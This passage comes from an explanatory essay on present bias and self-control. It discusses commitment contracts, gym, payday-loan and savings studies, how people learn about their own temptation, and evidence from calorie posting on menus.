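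These precautions might not rule out one mistaken belief. The tired person who overestimates the job when they see a full sink may do so even with the correct recipe time in front of them. They would then give the same answers as the tempted person, 4, 4 and −2, evening after evening. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to know what each expects cooking to feel like, and whether it does feel that way when they cook.

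## Commitment devices and the wish to keep options open

A researcher can also ask at breakfast what the person would pay to lose the option of takeaway that evening, or to keep it. Someone who expects to be tempted may pay to lose it, and someone whose train is unreliable may pay to keep it. With the figures used so far, and prices again in money that arrives some weeks later, the most each person would pay is:

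| Person | To lose takeaway | To keep takeaway |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted and aware of it (β = 0.5) | 4 | 0 |
| Tempted and naive (β = 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Cost estimate rises from 6 to 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Train is late one evening in five | 0 | 0.4 |

On four evenings out of five, the person with the unreliable train gains 5.5 by cooking. On the fifth they order takeaway and gain nothing, or lose 2 if they have to cook. That averages 4.4 with takeaway available and 4 without it. The naive person expects to cook even when takeaway is available, so they would pay nothing to remove it. Refusing to pay for a restriction therefore doesn't rule out temptation.

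Paying for a commitment device does not prove temptation either. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) imagine a runner called Rachel who, before training, promises a friend 1,000 dollars if she walks instead. She evidently expects to change her mind during the run. But she may know better then, because pain fades from memory and she felt none when she signed the contract. We cannot tell from her choices alone whether she is better informed before the run or during it.

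Bryan and colleagues conclude that researchers have to ask which commitments people sign up for and why. For example, a person may lock money away to keep it from relatives and feel no temptation to spend it themselves.

### Why an aware person may refuse

Laibson asked in the title of a 2015 paper why present-biased people don't make commitments. His numerical examples suggested that uncertainty about the future could be enough to deter them from committing. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version of this claim.

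Suppose the effort of cooking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.5, while the benefit is always 10. The effort then exceeds the benefit on 20% of evenings. A person who knows that their β is 0.8 will cook whenever the effort is below 8. Without access to takeaway, they would also cook on the 16% of evenings when the effort is between 8 and 10, and gain 1 each time on average. But they would also have to cook when the effort is above 10, and lose 1.25 each time on average. The restriction would gain them 0.16 an evening and lose them 0.25, so they refuse it even though they know they are tempted.

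A person with a β of 0.5 would accept the same restriction, because they give in much more often. But with a small forfeit of 2 for ordering, they would cook on only 8% more evenings and would pay the forfeit on 52%. They would lose 0.68 an evening on average, compared with 0.31 for the person with a β of 0.8. Carrera and colleagues show that, for many kinds of uncertainty, a penalty that is unattractive is most unattractive to the people who expect to be most tempted. A study that counts who signs up for penalties could therefore miss the people who are most tempted and most aware of it.

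### Putting a price on both

Casari compared the demand for commitment with the demand for flexibility in the laboratory, and Cofone applied the same comparison to personal data. Cofone offered 357 people in the United States a choice between two Starbucks vouchers. One was worth 7 dollars, but Cofone would publish the person's name and favourite drink on a promotional website. The other was worth 5 dollars and kept this information private. People could choose at once, or wait a week for an email with more details about the website and choose then.

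In the control group, waiting made no difference to the amounts. In the second group, people who waited got a dollar less, so anyone who waited was paying for flexibility. In the third group, people who chose at once got a dollar less. Cofone counted those who still took the private voucher immediately as paying for commitment, since they might have feared giving up their privacy later.

| Group | Private voucher at once | Disclosing voucher at once | Waited |
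|---|---|---|---|
| Control (119 people) | 30 (25%) | 63 (53%) | 26 (22%) |
| Waiting costs a dollar (118) | 24 (20%) | 77 (65%) | 17 (14%) |
| Choosing at once costs a dollar (120) | 12 (10%) | 35 (29%) | 73 (61%) |

More people paid for flexibility than for commitment. Cofone points out that charging a dollar cut the share who committed to the private voucher at once from 25% to 10%, but cut the share who kept their options open by waiting only from 22% to about 14%, a drop that could be due to chance. Cofone concludes that uncertainty about what companies do with data, more than temptation, explains why people who say they value privacy give it away.

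The figures support that only weakly. The gap between 14% and 10% is only a handful of people and could easily be due to chance. When choosing at once cost a dollar, 61% waited, but they may just have wanted the dollar. Another 29% of the people in that group gave up a dollar to take the disclosing voucher immediately, although every voucher would arrive on the same day whenever they chose. They bought neither privacy nor flexibility, and probably just wanted to be finished. Some of the 12 people who paid for "commitment" may have had the same motive.

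The experiment could hardly have detected temptation, because Cofone sent out all the vouchers a week after the email, so nobody could get one immediately, even at the later choice. Suppose a person with a β of 0.5 minds the disclosure as much as losing 3 dollars. The private voucher is worth 5 dollars to them, and the disclosing one is worth 7 − 3 = 4. When both the voucher and the disclosure are in the future, β halves these values to 2.5 and 2. They would therefore choose privacy at either date and have no reason to pay for commitment.

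If the voucher arrived at the moment of choice and the disclosure came later, the disclosing voucher would be worth 7 − 1.5 = 5.5 against 5, and the person would give in. Sending the voucher as soon as someone answered the email would have created that temptation. But the design did give everyone a reason to wait, by promising them new information. It shows that a few people will pay a dollar to know more before they disclose something, which is useful to know about privacy but doesn't settle the comparison with temptation.

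### Committing to more and to less

Carrera and colleagues tested for a more basic problem, that people may accept a commitment without wanting one. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional option can never pay more than the certain one, so economists usually treat choosing it as a sign that the person expects to need an incentive to go. Many members also answered the same question for 8 and 16 visits.

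The researchers then reversed the offer. Members could choose between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they came fewer than 12 times, and they had the same kind of choice for the other numbers of visits.

| Number of visits | Committed to at least this many | Committed to fewer | Share of those committing to more who also committed to fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 47% |
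| 12 | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Hardly anyone who joins a gym needs a penalty to stay away from it. Even if some members wanted to exercise less, they would not also want to push themselves above the same number of visits. Yet 67% of those who took a contract to make fewer than 12 visits also took one to make at least 12, compared with 49% of all members.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Only 3.5% failed an attention check, and excluding everyone who failed a check or made an obviously bad choice lowered demand for "fewer" contracts from 31% to 30%. Members who took both contracts also understood the difference between them. Those who expected to go more often thought they were more likely to meet the higher target and less likely to stay under the limit.

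Carrera and colleagues think people find commitment contracts hard to value, or like to say yes to whatever a researcher offers. Even unbiased errors inflate demand for something few people want. For example, if 5% of people want a contract and everyone picks the wrong option 10% of the time, 14% will take it.

This casts doubt on a large body of evidence. Carrera and colleagues list 33 studies of demand for commitment, and only 17 of them mention confusion, social pressure or similar explanations. On average, 22% of people took contracts that imposed a penalty when their own money was at stake, and 47% did when the money came from the experimenters. Price also matters in laboratory tests of menu choice. In Toussaert's experiment with the tempting story, 38% of participants removed the story when this was free and 26% when it cost them something.

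The contracts did change behaviour. Carrera and colleagues gave the 12-visit contract to some members at random, and it raised visits over the four weeks by 3.5 among those who had wanted it. But it raised visits by 4 among those who had not wanted it, so the contract was no better suited to those who chose it. And 35% of the members who had asked for it missed the target and lost the 80 dollars.

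### What people want, expect and do

In the same experiment, Carrera and colleagues used a better measure, comparing how often people wanted to go to the gym, expected to go and actually went. Forecasts and attendance are easy to record. Without payment, members expected to make 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2. When paid 7 dollars per visit, they expected to make 17.7 and made 13.3.

What people want is harder to observe, and the researchers inferred it from the value that people put on a bonus. Suppose a member forecasts 8 visits, and someone offers to raise their bonus by a dollar a visit. If they have no wish to change their own behaviour, the rise is worth about 8 dollars to them. It may lead them to go slightly more often, but the extra visits are ones that were almost worth making already and almost not worth making, so they add next to nothing. If the member would pay 9.50 dollars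 for the rise, the remaining 1.50 is what they would give to make themselves go more. Carrera and colleagues call it the behaviour change premium:

premium = [w(p + 1) − w(p)] − ½ [a(p) + a(p + 1)]

Here w(p) is the most the person would pay for a bonus of p dollars per visit, and a(p) is the number of visits they expect to make with that bonus.

The average premium was 1.20 dollars. This average excludes the step from no bonus to one dollar, because people may have liked just being offered something. Members expected to visit the gym 0.67 more times for each extra dollar, so they valued each additional future visit at about 1.78 dollars.

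Errors distort this measure less than they distort a count of contracts, because a person can value a bonus too highly or too little, and in a large group these mistakes cancel out. The premium was negative in a third of the individual answers, so it is a poor guide to any one person. A bonus also puts nothing at risk, so someone with an unpredictable schedule has no reason to refuse it. The method depends on honest forecasts, since Carrera and colleagues did not pay people for accurate ones. They feared that such payments might lead members to name a high number to motivate themselves.

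For the dinner, the three quantities over 20 evenings would be:

| Person | Dinners they want to cook | Dinners they expect to cook | Dinners they cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted and aware of it | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tempted and naive | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Cost estimate rises from 6 to 12 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Train is late one evening in five | 16 | 16 | 16 |

A gap between what people want to do and what they expect to do suggests that they foresee temptation, but someone who knows that a full sink will make the job look worse than it is would show the same gap. A gap between what people expect to do and what they actually do can mean either that they failed to foresee temptation or that they misjudged the recipe, since the figures are identical in both cases.

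Carrera and colleagues also have some evidence on this gap. They began by showing half the members a graph of their own visits over the past 20 weeks. In the first round this changed nothing. In later rounds they also asked members to work out their weekly average from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about a visit a week. Forecasts then became more accurate, but were still too high.

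The information raised the premium by 1.36 dollars, from 0.66 dollars among members who did not receive it. If members had been too optimistic only because they overlooked obstacles such as late meetings, a more accurate forecast should have left the premium about the same. Members who learned that they would go less often than they had thought also became willing to pay more to change that, as one would expect if they had underestimated their own temptation. The information may also have made some of them feel guilty, and guilt could raise the premium without improving their self-knowledge. Still, few other experiments come as close to separating false beliefs about oneself from false beliefs about the task.

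To estimate β from these answers, Carrera and colleagues assumed a particular spread of daily costs. They estimate members' actual β at 0.55 and the β members expected of themselves at 0.84, which means members recognised about a third of their present bias. Members value the later benefits of a visit at $9.66. On the day, they act as if those benefits were worth $5.31, but in advance they predict that they will act as if the benefits were worth $8.11. Another assumption about costs gave similar β estimates, 0.51 and 0.82. Allcott and colleagues have since used the method to study payday borrowers.

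Members who committed to more visits were only slightly more present-biased (had slightly lower values of β) than the rest, and those who overestimated their attendance most were more likely to sign. The fuller information made people more aware of their present bias and less confident of reaching the target. It lowered demand for contracts to visit more by 8 percentage points, from 52% among those who did not receive it. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the 12-visit contract lost an average of $18.69 each, even after counting the benefits of exercise.

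### Choices that people make repeatedly

A person who accepts an unfamiliar offer may change their mind after a few weeks. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, followed full-time data entry workers in India for 13 months. On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. They earned the normal rate if they reached it (0.03 rupees per correct entry, according to *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, J-PAL's summary of the experiment) and half that rate if they fell short. A target could lower their pay rate but never raise it, yet workers set one 36% of the time. Setting a target raised their output by about 6%.

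The researchers also found a sign of temptation that did not depend on whether workers wanted a target. They paid all workers weekly but randomly assigned them different paydays. Output was 8% higher on paydays than at the start of the pay week. Typing is no easier on a payday, and a mistaken belief about the work would not change with the payday. Ordinary impatience cannot explain the increase either, because it would require a constant discount rate of 4% a day, at which 100 rupees due in a year would be worth less than a hundredth of a rupee now.

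Workers whose output rose most towards payday (a large "payday effect") should have the strongest present bias, and so the most to gain from a target. At first, many workers tried targets whether or not their output followed this pattern. After two months, workers with a large payday effect were 20 percentage points more likely to set a target than workers with a small effect. The payday effect did not change with experience, so workers seem to have learned whether a target helped them while the temptation stayed the same. Two separate signs of temptation, the payday effect and the choice to set a target, came to appear in the same people, which is much better evidence than either sign alone.

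A tempted worker should be keener to set a target the evening before than on the morning itself, because the effort is further away. Contrary to this prediction, Kaur and colleagues found about the same demand at both times. But in the evening, workers didn't yet know how fast the network would be or how long their commute would take. When there was little such uncertainty, they did prefer to set targets the evening before. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the prediction had failed, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, the same workers wanted both to bind themselves and to wait for information, and a test that sorts people into one group or the other would misclassify them.

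Drinking is a harder case because the temptation is stronger and the person may be poor. *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) reports a three-week study of 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India, who could choose between a fixed payment and one that depended on their being sober. A majority were willing to give up substantial sums for the incentive to stay sober, although the share who chose it ranged from 31% to 55% depending on the terms and the occasion.

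Carrera and colleagues suggest that repeated decisions, like those in the studies of typists and drivers, may matter for interpreting demand for commitment. A driver who takes the sobriety payment again after losing money on it is unlikely to have misunderstood the offer. The drivers also had far more at stake than the gym members. Confusion and a wish to please the researchers remain possible explanations, and Schilbach discusses both.

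The incentives reduced daytime drinking but not drinking overall. They also raised savings by 50%, though earnings did not change significantly. Drivers who were sober for more of the day kept more of the money they earned, which suggests that incentives aimed at drinking also helped them resist the temptation to spend.

### Commitments that fail

People who know they will be tempted may still misjudge how strongly. In the dinner example, a person with a β of 0.5 who believes it is 0.55 expects cooking to be worth −0.5 at seven. They ask a friend to collect a forfeit of 0.6 if they order, and think that will be enough to make them cook. At seven, cooking is worth −1, so they order anyway and pay the forfeit. The commitment has left them worse off than if they had made none.

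John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found something very similar among savers in the Philippines. A bank offered people an account in which they promised to make regular deposits towards a goal such as school fees, and chose their own penalty for falling three deposits behind. Of the 423 people offered the account, 27% accepted. The account raised average savings considerably, but 55% of those who opened it defaulted and lost their penalty, roughly a day's wage.

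The penalties look too small to have prevented many defaults, as 80% of savers had chosen the lowest one that the bank allowed. Bad luck could explain some defaults, since a saver who falls ill may be right to stop, but it should occur throughout the savings period. Of the 63 people who defaulted, 35 made no deposit after the opening one and another 8 made only one more. Savers in the area reported emergencies at a rate of about 3% a week, far too low to explain why so many stopped so early.

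John measured how aware people were of their temptation by asking them to imagine winning ten restaurant vouchers valid for two years. They said how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Among people whose choices about money showed present bias, each additional voucher of reported temptation lowered the chance of opening the account by six or seven percentage points. Those who opened one despite reporting strong temptation chose larger penalties. This result is based on about 70 present-biased people and a hypothetical question, but it agrees with what happened when Carrera and colleagues gave gym members more information. In both studies, the people who best understood their temptation were less likely to accept a weak commitment.

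Other savers may have been protecting their money from their families. The bank also offered a separate group an account that blocked withdrawals and required no further deposits. In that group, 42% took it, and people who faced heavy requests for money from relatives and friends were somewhat more likely to do so. They were no more likely to take the account with regular deposits, from which they could still withdraw by defaulting. Someone who blocks the takeaway app may likewise be trying to stop a housemate from using it.

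A failed commitment can be more informative than a successful one. A person who sets a forfeit for not cooking, fully expects to cook, and then pays the forfeit foresaw some temptation but still predicted their own behavior wrongly. If their train was on time and the recipe was no longer than they expected, they were most likely wrong about themselves.

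## Forecasts and learning over repeated choices

Someone who loses a forfeit once may have misjudged themselves. If they lose it every month, they have had plenty of chances to notice. Repeated choices therefore also provide evidence on whether people get better at predicting their own behaviour, and whether the behaviour changes when they do.

### What repetition should change

Suppose a person plans each morning to cook that evening, and believes they keep such plans at a rate of either 80% or 20%. At first they are 90% sure the rate is 80%, so they put the chance of cooking at 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. A takeaway is four times as likely if the rate is 20%, so each one divides the odds in favour of the 80% rate by four. After four takeaways in a row, those odds have gone from 9 to 1 in favour to about 28 to 1 against, and the forecast chance of cooking has fallen to 22%.

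A few evenings can therefore remove most of the forecast gap, the difference between how a person expects to behave and how they do. The exception is someone who is certain of their future self-control, as O'Donoghue and Rabin assume, because no evidence can change a belief held with certainty. Ali (2011) points out in *Learning Self-Control* that such a person may see their beliefs contradicted in every period, and that economists usually just assume the person never revises them.

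The same arithmetic applies to beliefs about the recipe, so a closing gap doesn't show which belief was wrong. The difference is in what the person still wants afterwards. The table covers 20 evenings.

| Person | Dinners they first expect to cook | Dinners they expect to cook after learning | Dinners they still want to cook | Dinners they cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted and naive | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
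| Thought the effort was 6, but it is 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort is 6, but looks like 12 at seven | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Always believed the effort was 12, but it is 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Train is late one evening in five | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

After learning, the person who misjudged the recipe no longer wants to cook it, while the naive person still wants to. The pattern most typical of temptation is therefore that a person accurately forecasts their behaviour but still wants to change it.

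The person who overestimates the effort of cooking when they see a full sink shows the same pattern as the tempted person, but their choices should differ after each has cooked a few times. The first would find that the effort was only 6 and should gradually stop overestimating it. The tempted person already knew it was 6 and orders again the next day.

### Borrowers who saw it coming

Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. A typical one costs 15 dollars for every 100 borrowed over two weeks, and many people repay it and then borrow again. Critics describe this as a debt trap that borrowers fail to foresee. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked customers of a large lender in Indiana how likely they were to take another payday loan in the next eight weeks, then checked whether they did.

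The 1,205 borrowers put their chance of borrowing again at 70% on average. Among those the researchers offered no reward, 74% borrowed again. The least experienced quarter, who had taken three loans or fewer from the lender in the past six months, underestimated their borrowing by 20 percentage points. The other three quarters were right on average. Before releasing these results, Allcott and colleagues told 103 experts that about 70% of borrowers would borrow again. The experts guessed that borrowers would predict only 40%.

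Borrowers foresaw their behaviour but wanted to change it. The researchers offered people 100 dollars if they stayed out of payday debt for the eight weeks, and asked what guaranteed sum they would accept instead. By the same reasoning as in the gym study, someone with no wish to change their own behaviour would have valued the offer at about 40 dollars, but borrowers valued it at 52. They also disliked risk, valuing a 50% chance of 100 dollars at only 42, so the extra 12 dollars probably understates how much they wanted to borrow less.

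The survey described the offer as "extra motivation", which may have encouraged some people to value it, but the survey also said that guaranteed money would avoid pressure. More than half the borrowers said they would very much like such motivation.

The experienced and inexperienced borrowers were different people, so the contrast between them may not be due to learning. Allcott and colleagues reply that people who foresee their own borrowing should borrow less and drop out of the experienced group, so the contrast would understate learning. The more experienced borrowers were more accurate mainly because they predicted more borrowing, not because they borrowed less. This is the pattern for the tempted person in the table, whose forecast moves towards their behaviour.

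It is less clear what the experienced borrowers had learned, because beginners may have misjudged their bills instead of their self-control. In the researchers' model, expecting repayment to be 10% less painful than it is leads to the same forecast as overestimating one's future β by a ninth. The shrinking gap therefore cannot be used to separate temptation from mistaken belief. The 12-dollar premium is better evidence, because borrowers paid it even though their forecasts were nearly right.

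### The same people before and after

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, followed 187 people through two work dates. On each date, they could complete up to 40 screens of a dull task, such as moving sliders to set positions. About five days before each date, they predicted how likely they were to complete at least 20 screens and chose how much work they would like to commit to.

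At first, people put their chance of completing 20 screens on the second date at 61.4% on average. After the first date, they lowered it to 53.7%. In fact, 43.6% completed 20 screens, so a single experience had closed about two fifths of the gap between forecast and behaviour. Behaviour on the first date strongly predicted behaviour on the second. Of those who had completed 20 screens, 73% did so again, compared with 9% of the others. Given their initial optimism and what their first-date behaviour indicated about the second, people changed their forecasts by about as much as Bayes' rule would justify.

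The amount of work people wanted to do changed much less. The share who committed to at least 20 screens exceeded the share who did that many by 16.4 percentage points on the first date and 14.8 points on the second. By the second date they knew how dull the task was, so ignorance of the work is a poor explanation for that difference. However, the commitment had only a 5% chance of taking effect, so people could state an ambition with little risk of being held to it.

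People learned equally well when the second task was counting zeros instead of moving sliders. This suggests that they learned something about themselves, though they could also have learned that they dislike tedious work on a screen. In the 2022 version of the study, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude that this kind of updating would eventually eliminate naivety. The typists whom Kaur and colleagues followed also seem to have learned about themselves from experience.

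### Gaps that stay open

Other studies find much less self-knowledge. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 people choose over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages. People chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was set for any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin compare these choices with people's predictions and estimate that participants understood only 9% to 18% of their present bias. Someone with a β of 0.83 would therefore predict their own choices as if their β were 0.97 or 0.98.

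The payday borrowers had a similar average β, between 0.74 and 0.83, but foresaw almost all of the effect of their present bias. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people learn better when the stakes are high, the feedback is clear and the choice comes up often. An unfamiliar laboratory task has low stakes, and so does a missed evening at the gym. Their explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in who took part and how the researchers measured forecasts, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference matters.

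Gym members have many chances to learn, yet they seem to remain optimistic about how often they will go. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the contracts and attendance of 7,752 members of three New England clubs. People who chose a monthly fee of more than 70 dollars went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over 17 dollars a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them 10 dollars a visit, and each lost about 600 dollars over their membership.

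Gym users' forecasts suggest that people don't choose a monthly fee mainly to counter temptation they foresee by making each extra visit free. In a separate survey, 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall expected to make 9.5 visits in the next month, more than twice the 4.17 that members of the New England clubs made. When the researchers asked them to imagine going five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass. The comparison is rough because the forecasts and the visits come from different people, though attendance in the clubs varied little with age or sex.

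Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost the member 187 dollars in fees. Ali suggests that new members may keep paying while they find out whether the gym suits them. But DellaVigna and Malmendier measured the delay among people who had paid no joining fee and could have left and rejoined at little cost, so they had little reason to keep paying while they decided.

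DellaVigna and Malmendier list eight findings about the members and compare them with possible explanations. Two explanations fit all eight. People may overestimate their future self-control, or they may overestimate how efficiently they will get things done. So even a forecast gap that lasts for months could come from either false belief.

### Why experience may teach nothing

A person can learn how they respond to an option only if they sometimes face it. In the laboratory, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann found that participants' forecasts improved about eight times as much as the participants had expected. Someone who expects to learn so little has little reason to test themselves.

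Ali works out what happens when people lose something by testing themselves. In the earlier example, the effort of cooking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12.5, and the benefit is 10. Now the person doesn't know whether their β is 0.8 or 0.5. With takeaway available, an evening is worth 3.84 on average if their β is 0.8, and 3 if it is 0.5. Without takeaway, it is worth 3.75 in both cases. A person who thinks only about the next evening should keep takeaway available if they are at least 89% sure that their β is 0.8.

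Suppose they start out 95% sure that their β is 0.8 rather than 0.5. Someone with a β of 0.8 orders on 36% of evenings and someone with a β of 0.5 on 60%, so one takeaway lowers their confidence to 92% and a second lowers it to 87%. They then block the app for good. If their β is really 0.8, there is a 13% chance that they order on both of the first two evenings. After blocking the app they cook every night, as they would with either β, so they get no evidence that could restore their confidence. A more patient person would leave the app unblocked for longer, but Ali shows that they may also block it too soon.

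An observer who saw someone insist on a restriction, believing they need it, would overestimate the temptation. The opposite error, overconfidence, cannot last in this model, because the person who makes it leaves takeaway available and keeps seeing themselves order it. Ali therefore has to explain the gym members' optimism as temporary, held by newcomers who learn slowly.

Milder restrictions can allow learning to continue. In Ali's example, a saver locks away part of their money. If they sometimes leave some of the rest unspent, they learn that they have more self-control than they feared. The person who always believed that cooking costs 12 also doesn't learn, because they never try it. They have no forecast gap, so an observer couldn't detect the mistaken belief from their predictions.

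People can also fail to learn because they don't see what their choices were worth. Suppose someone knows only that they cook on 40% of evenings. This fits both a β of 0.5 with an effort between 0 and 12.5 and a β of 0.8 with an effort between 3 and 15.5. Removing takeaway would raise the average value of an evening from 3 to 3.75 in the first case, but lower it from 1.8 to 0.75 in the second. Ali proves that, without feedback on what their choices were worth, a person may keep an option open that they would be better off without.

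Some of the missing feedback about dinner is easy to get. A person who recorded how much effort cooking took on the evenings they cooked would find an average of 2.5 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. The benefits for health or savings may take years to appear, so people will learn about them slowly.

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann asked for new forecasts soon after the first work date. They suggest that when more time passes, people may also stay naive because they remember their past behavior poorly or too favorably. This would fit the gym members in the previous section, whose forecasts improved only when they had worked out their own average attendance.

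Tastes may also change while the person is learning about them. If each month of takeaway leaves someone more out of practice, cooking gets a little harder every month. A forecast based on last month's effort will then be too hopeful each time, even if the person feels no temptation. Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a study of 836 new gym members who predicted an average of three visits a week. They made two in the first week, and after eight weeks they were down to one a week. The shortfall in the first week looks like optimism, but the later decline could also be due to the novelty wearing off.

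### Right forecasts for the wrong reason

An accurate forecast doesn't guarantee self-knowledge either. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2024), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, consider people who never revise their view of their own self-control, and who remember what they did but not why. When they behave worse than they predicted, they blame something other than their self-control.

In a simplified version of the dinner example, a person has a β of 0.5 but is sure that it is 1, and the effort of cooking varies from 0 to 12.5. They cook when the effort is below 5, which happens on 40% of evenings, but they believe they cook whenever it is below 10. They can explain the 40% only by concluding that the effort varies from 5 to 17.5. From then on they predict their behaviour perfectly, and they see no reason to block takeaway because they think they order it only when cooking isn't worth the effort.

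In this case temptation has caused a mistaken belief about the work. If the belief also makes cooking look harder each evening, the person will cook even less. Heidhues and colleagues see hints of this among smokers. Those who think smoking has benefits, such as helping them concentrate, also tend to think other activities are just as dangerous, though neither claim supports the other. Both beliefs could be excuses for the same habit, but some people may simply agree with anything that favours smoking.

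Heidhues and colleagues argue that the experienced payday borrowers only appeared sophisticated. Inexperienced borrowers had an estimated β of 0.73 and a perceived β of 0.92, while both were 0.86 for experienced borrowers. If borrowers had learned the truth about themselves, their perceived β should have fallen to meet their true β, whereas an economist's estimate of their true β should have risen to meet the perceived one if they had found something else to blame. The estimate of true β rose about twice as much as perceived β fell, which favours the explanation that they blamed something else. However, the two groups may also have differed from the start.

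The borrowers' willingness to pay for the incentive is still evidence of temptation. Someone who blamed everything on their bills and believed their β was 1 would have paid no premium. If Heidhues and colleagues are right, the borrowers knew they were tempted but underestimated how much.

A change in incentives can expose the error. Suppose the person with a β of 0.5 gets a later reward worth 2 for every dinner they cook. They now cook when the effort is below 6, which happens on 48% of evenings instead of 40%. They predict 48% if they know their own β, but 56% if they blame the effort. Someone who feels no temptation, and for whom the effort really does vary from 5 to 17.5, also predicts 56% and does cook that often.

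The payday study included such a change. Borrowers expected the 100-dollar offer to lower their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, but it lowered it by only about 4, and experienced borrowers were no better at predicting this. The simplest version of the model also predicts an overestimate, but a much smaller one. In it, people overestimate their response by a factor equal to the ratio of perceived to true β, which is about 1.3 for the inexperienced borrowers, whereas the actual overestimate was fivefold. Many may have forgotten the offer, since people claimed only 44% of the 100-dollar gift cards they had earned.

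## Giving, seeking and avoiding information

People can learn slowly from experience, or learn the wrong lesson. A researcher can instead give a person the fact they seem to be missing and see whether they choose differently. Someone who orders takeaway only because they overestimate the effort of cooking should then cook. Someone with a β of 0.5 who already knows the true effort learns nothing new and still orders.

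### Supplying the missing fact

A message that gives information usually has other effects too. Suppose an app tells the person at half past six that tonight's recipe takes 25 minutes. This may correct a false belief, but it also reminds them of the plan, takes their attention off the takeaway menu and perhaps makes them feel watched. Any of these other effects could lead a tempted person to cook even if they already knew the cooking time. A change of choice is therefore evidence of mistaken belief only if the same reminder without the cooking time would have had less effect.

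Even a clean result does not rule out temptation. The person described earlier with a β of 0.8 orders only because they are present-biased and also overestimate the effort, so correcting the estimate would be enough to make them cook. Conversely, someone with a β of 0.5 who believes that cooking costs 12 is badly mistaken, but would still order after being corrected, because the correction raises the evening value of cooking only from −7 to −1.

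A message may also fail to change what a person chooses because they didn't notice or believe it, they already knew the fact, or the fact doesn't matter much to them. Asking for their estimate before and after the message would rule out some of these explanations.

The direction in which people's choices change can help to separate the effect of facts from the effect of reminders. A reminder to eat well should push everyone the same way, whereas the effect of a fact depends on what people believed before.

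### Calories on the menu

In April 2008 Starbucks began showing calories on its menu boards in New York, as a new city law required. Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen (2010), in *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants*, compared 222 Starbucks stores there with 94 in Boston and Philadelphia, using more than 100 million transactions. Average calories per purchase fell by 6%, from 247 to 232, and the effect lasted for the roughly ten months they could follow it. Calories from food fell by 14%, mostly because people bought fewer food items, while calories from drinks barely changed.

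This fits customers' earlier mistakes. In surveys in Seattle and San Francisco, before either city's stores posted calories, about three quarters of customers overestimated the calories in the drink they had just bought. About three quarters of those who had bought food underestimated its calories. So customers mostly learned that drinks had fewer calories than they thought and that food had more. If the boards had merely reminded people to eat less, drink calories should have fallen too.

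Seattle's law provides another check because it exempted the pastry case, so the boards there showed calories for drinks but for almost no food. If the boards had worked as a general reminder, they should still have put some customers off pastries, but food calories rose slightly, by 0.8 per purchase. Drink calories fell by 4.6, which is harder to explain by learning, since most customers had overestimated the calories in drinks.

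Bollinger and colleagues also followed 884 cardholders who bought from Starbucks both in New York and outside it. After the law took effect, these commuters bought 12% fewer calories per visit at stores outside the city, which did not post calories. The reduction appeared only after they had visited a New York store that posted them. This supports learning, because people can remember a calorie count when they can't see it. But the estimate is imprecise enough that chance could explain it, and guilt prompted by the posted counts could persist outside the city just as easily as memory of them.

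Other evidence suggests the boards changed what people paid attention to. After Seattle's law took effect, the share of customers there who named calories, health or nutrition as an important reason for their choice rose from 6.3% to 14.4%. In San Francisco it rose only from 6.5% to 10.1%. Customers' guesses about calories became more accurate in both cities, and the difference between the cities' improvements could be due to chance. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that learning and greater attention both played a part.

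Most later estimates of the effect are smaller. *A Meta-Analysis to Determine the Impact of Restaurant Menu Labeling on Calories* found a reduction of 115 calories in laboratory studies but no change in real restaurants. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a review published in January 2025, combines 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants in total. On average, labels led people to choose 11 fewer calories in a 600-calorie meal, a reduction of 1.8%. The reviewers are confident in that figure, but much less confident in their estimate that people ate 35 fewer calories.

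The way a menu presents calorie figures may also matter. *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns* describes a meta-analysis by Sinclair and colleagues in which calorie figures alone had no clear effect. When the menu also put the figures in context or interpreted them, people chose 67 fewer calories. This would be evidence of mistaken belief only if the addition helped people understand the figures, and they may instead have taken it as a message about what they ought to order.

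England required large restaurant and takeaway businesses to post calories from April 2022. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy*, surveyed 6,578 customers before and after the change. On average, people underestimated their meals by 247 calories before it and by 217 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between the two samples, the improvement was 61 calories, but the number of calories purchased did not fall.

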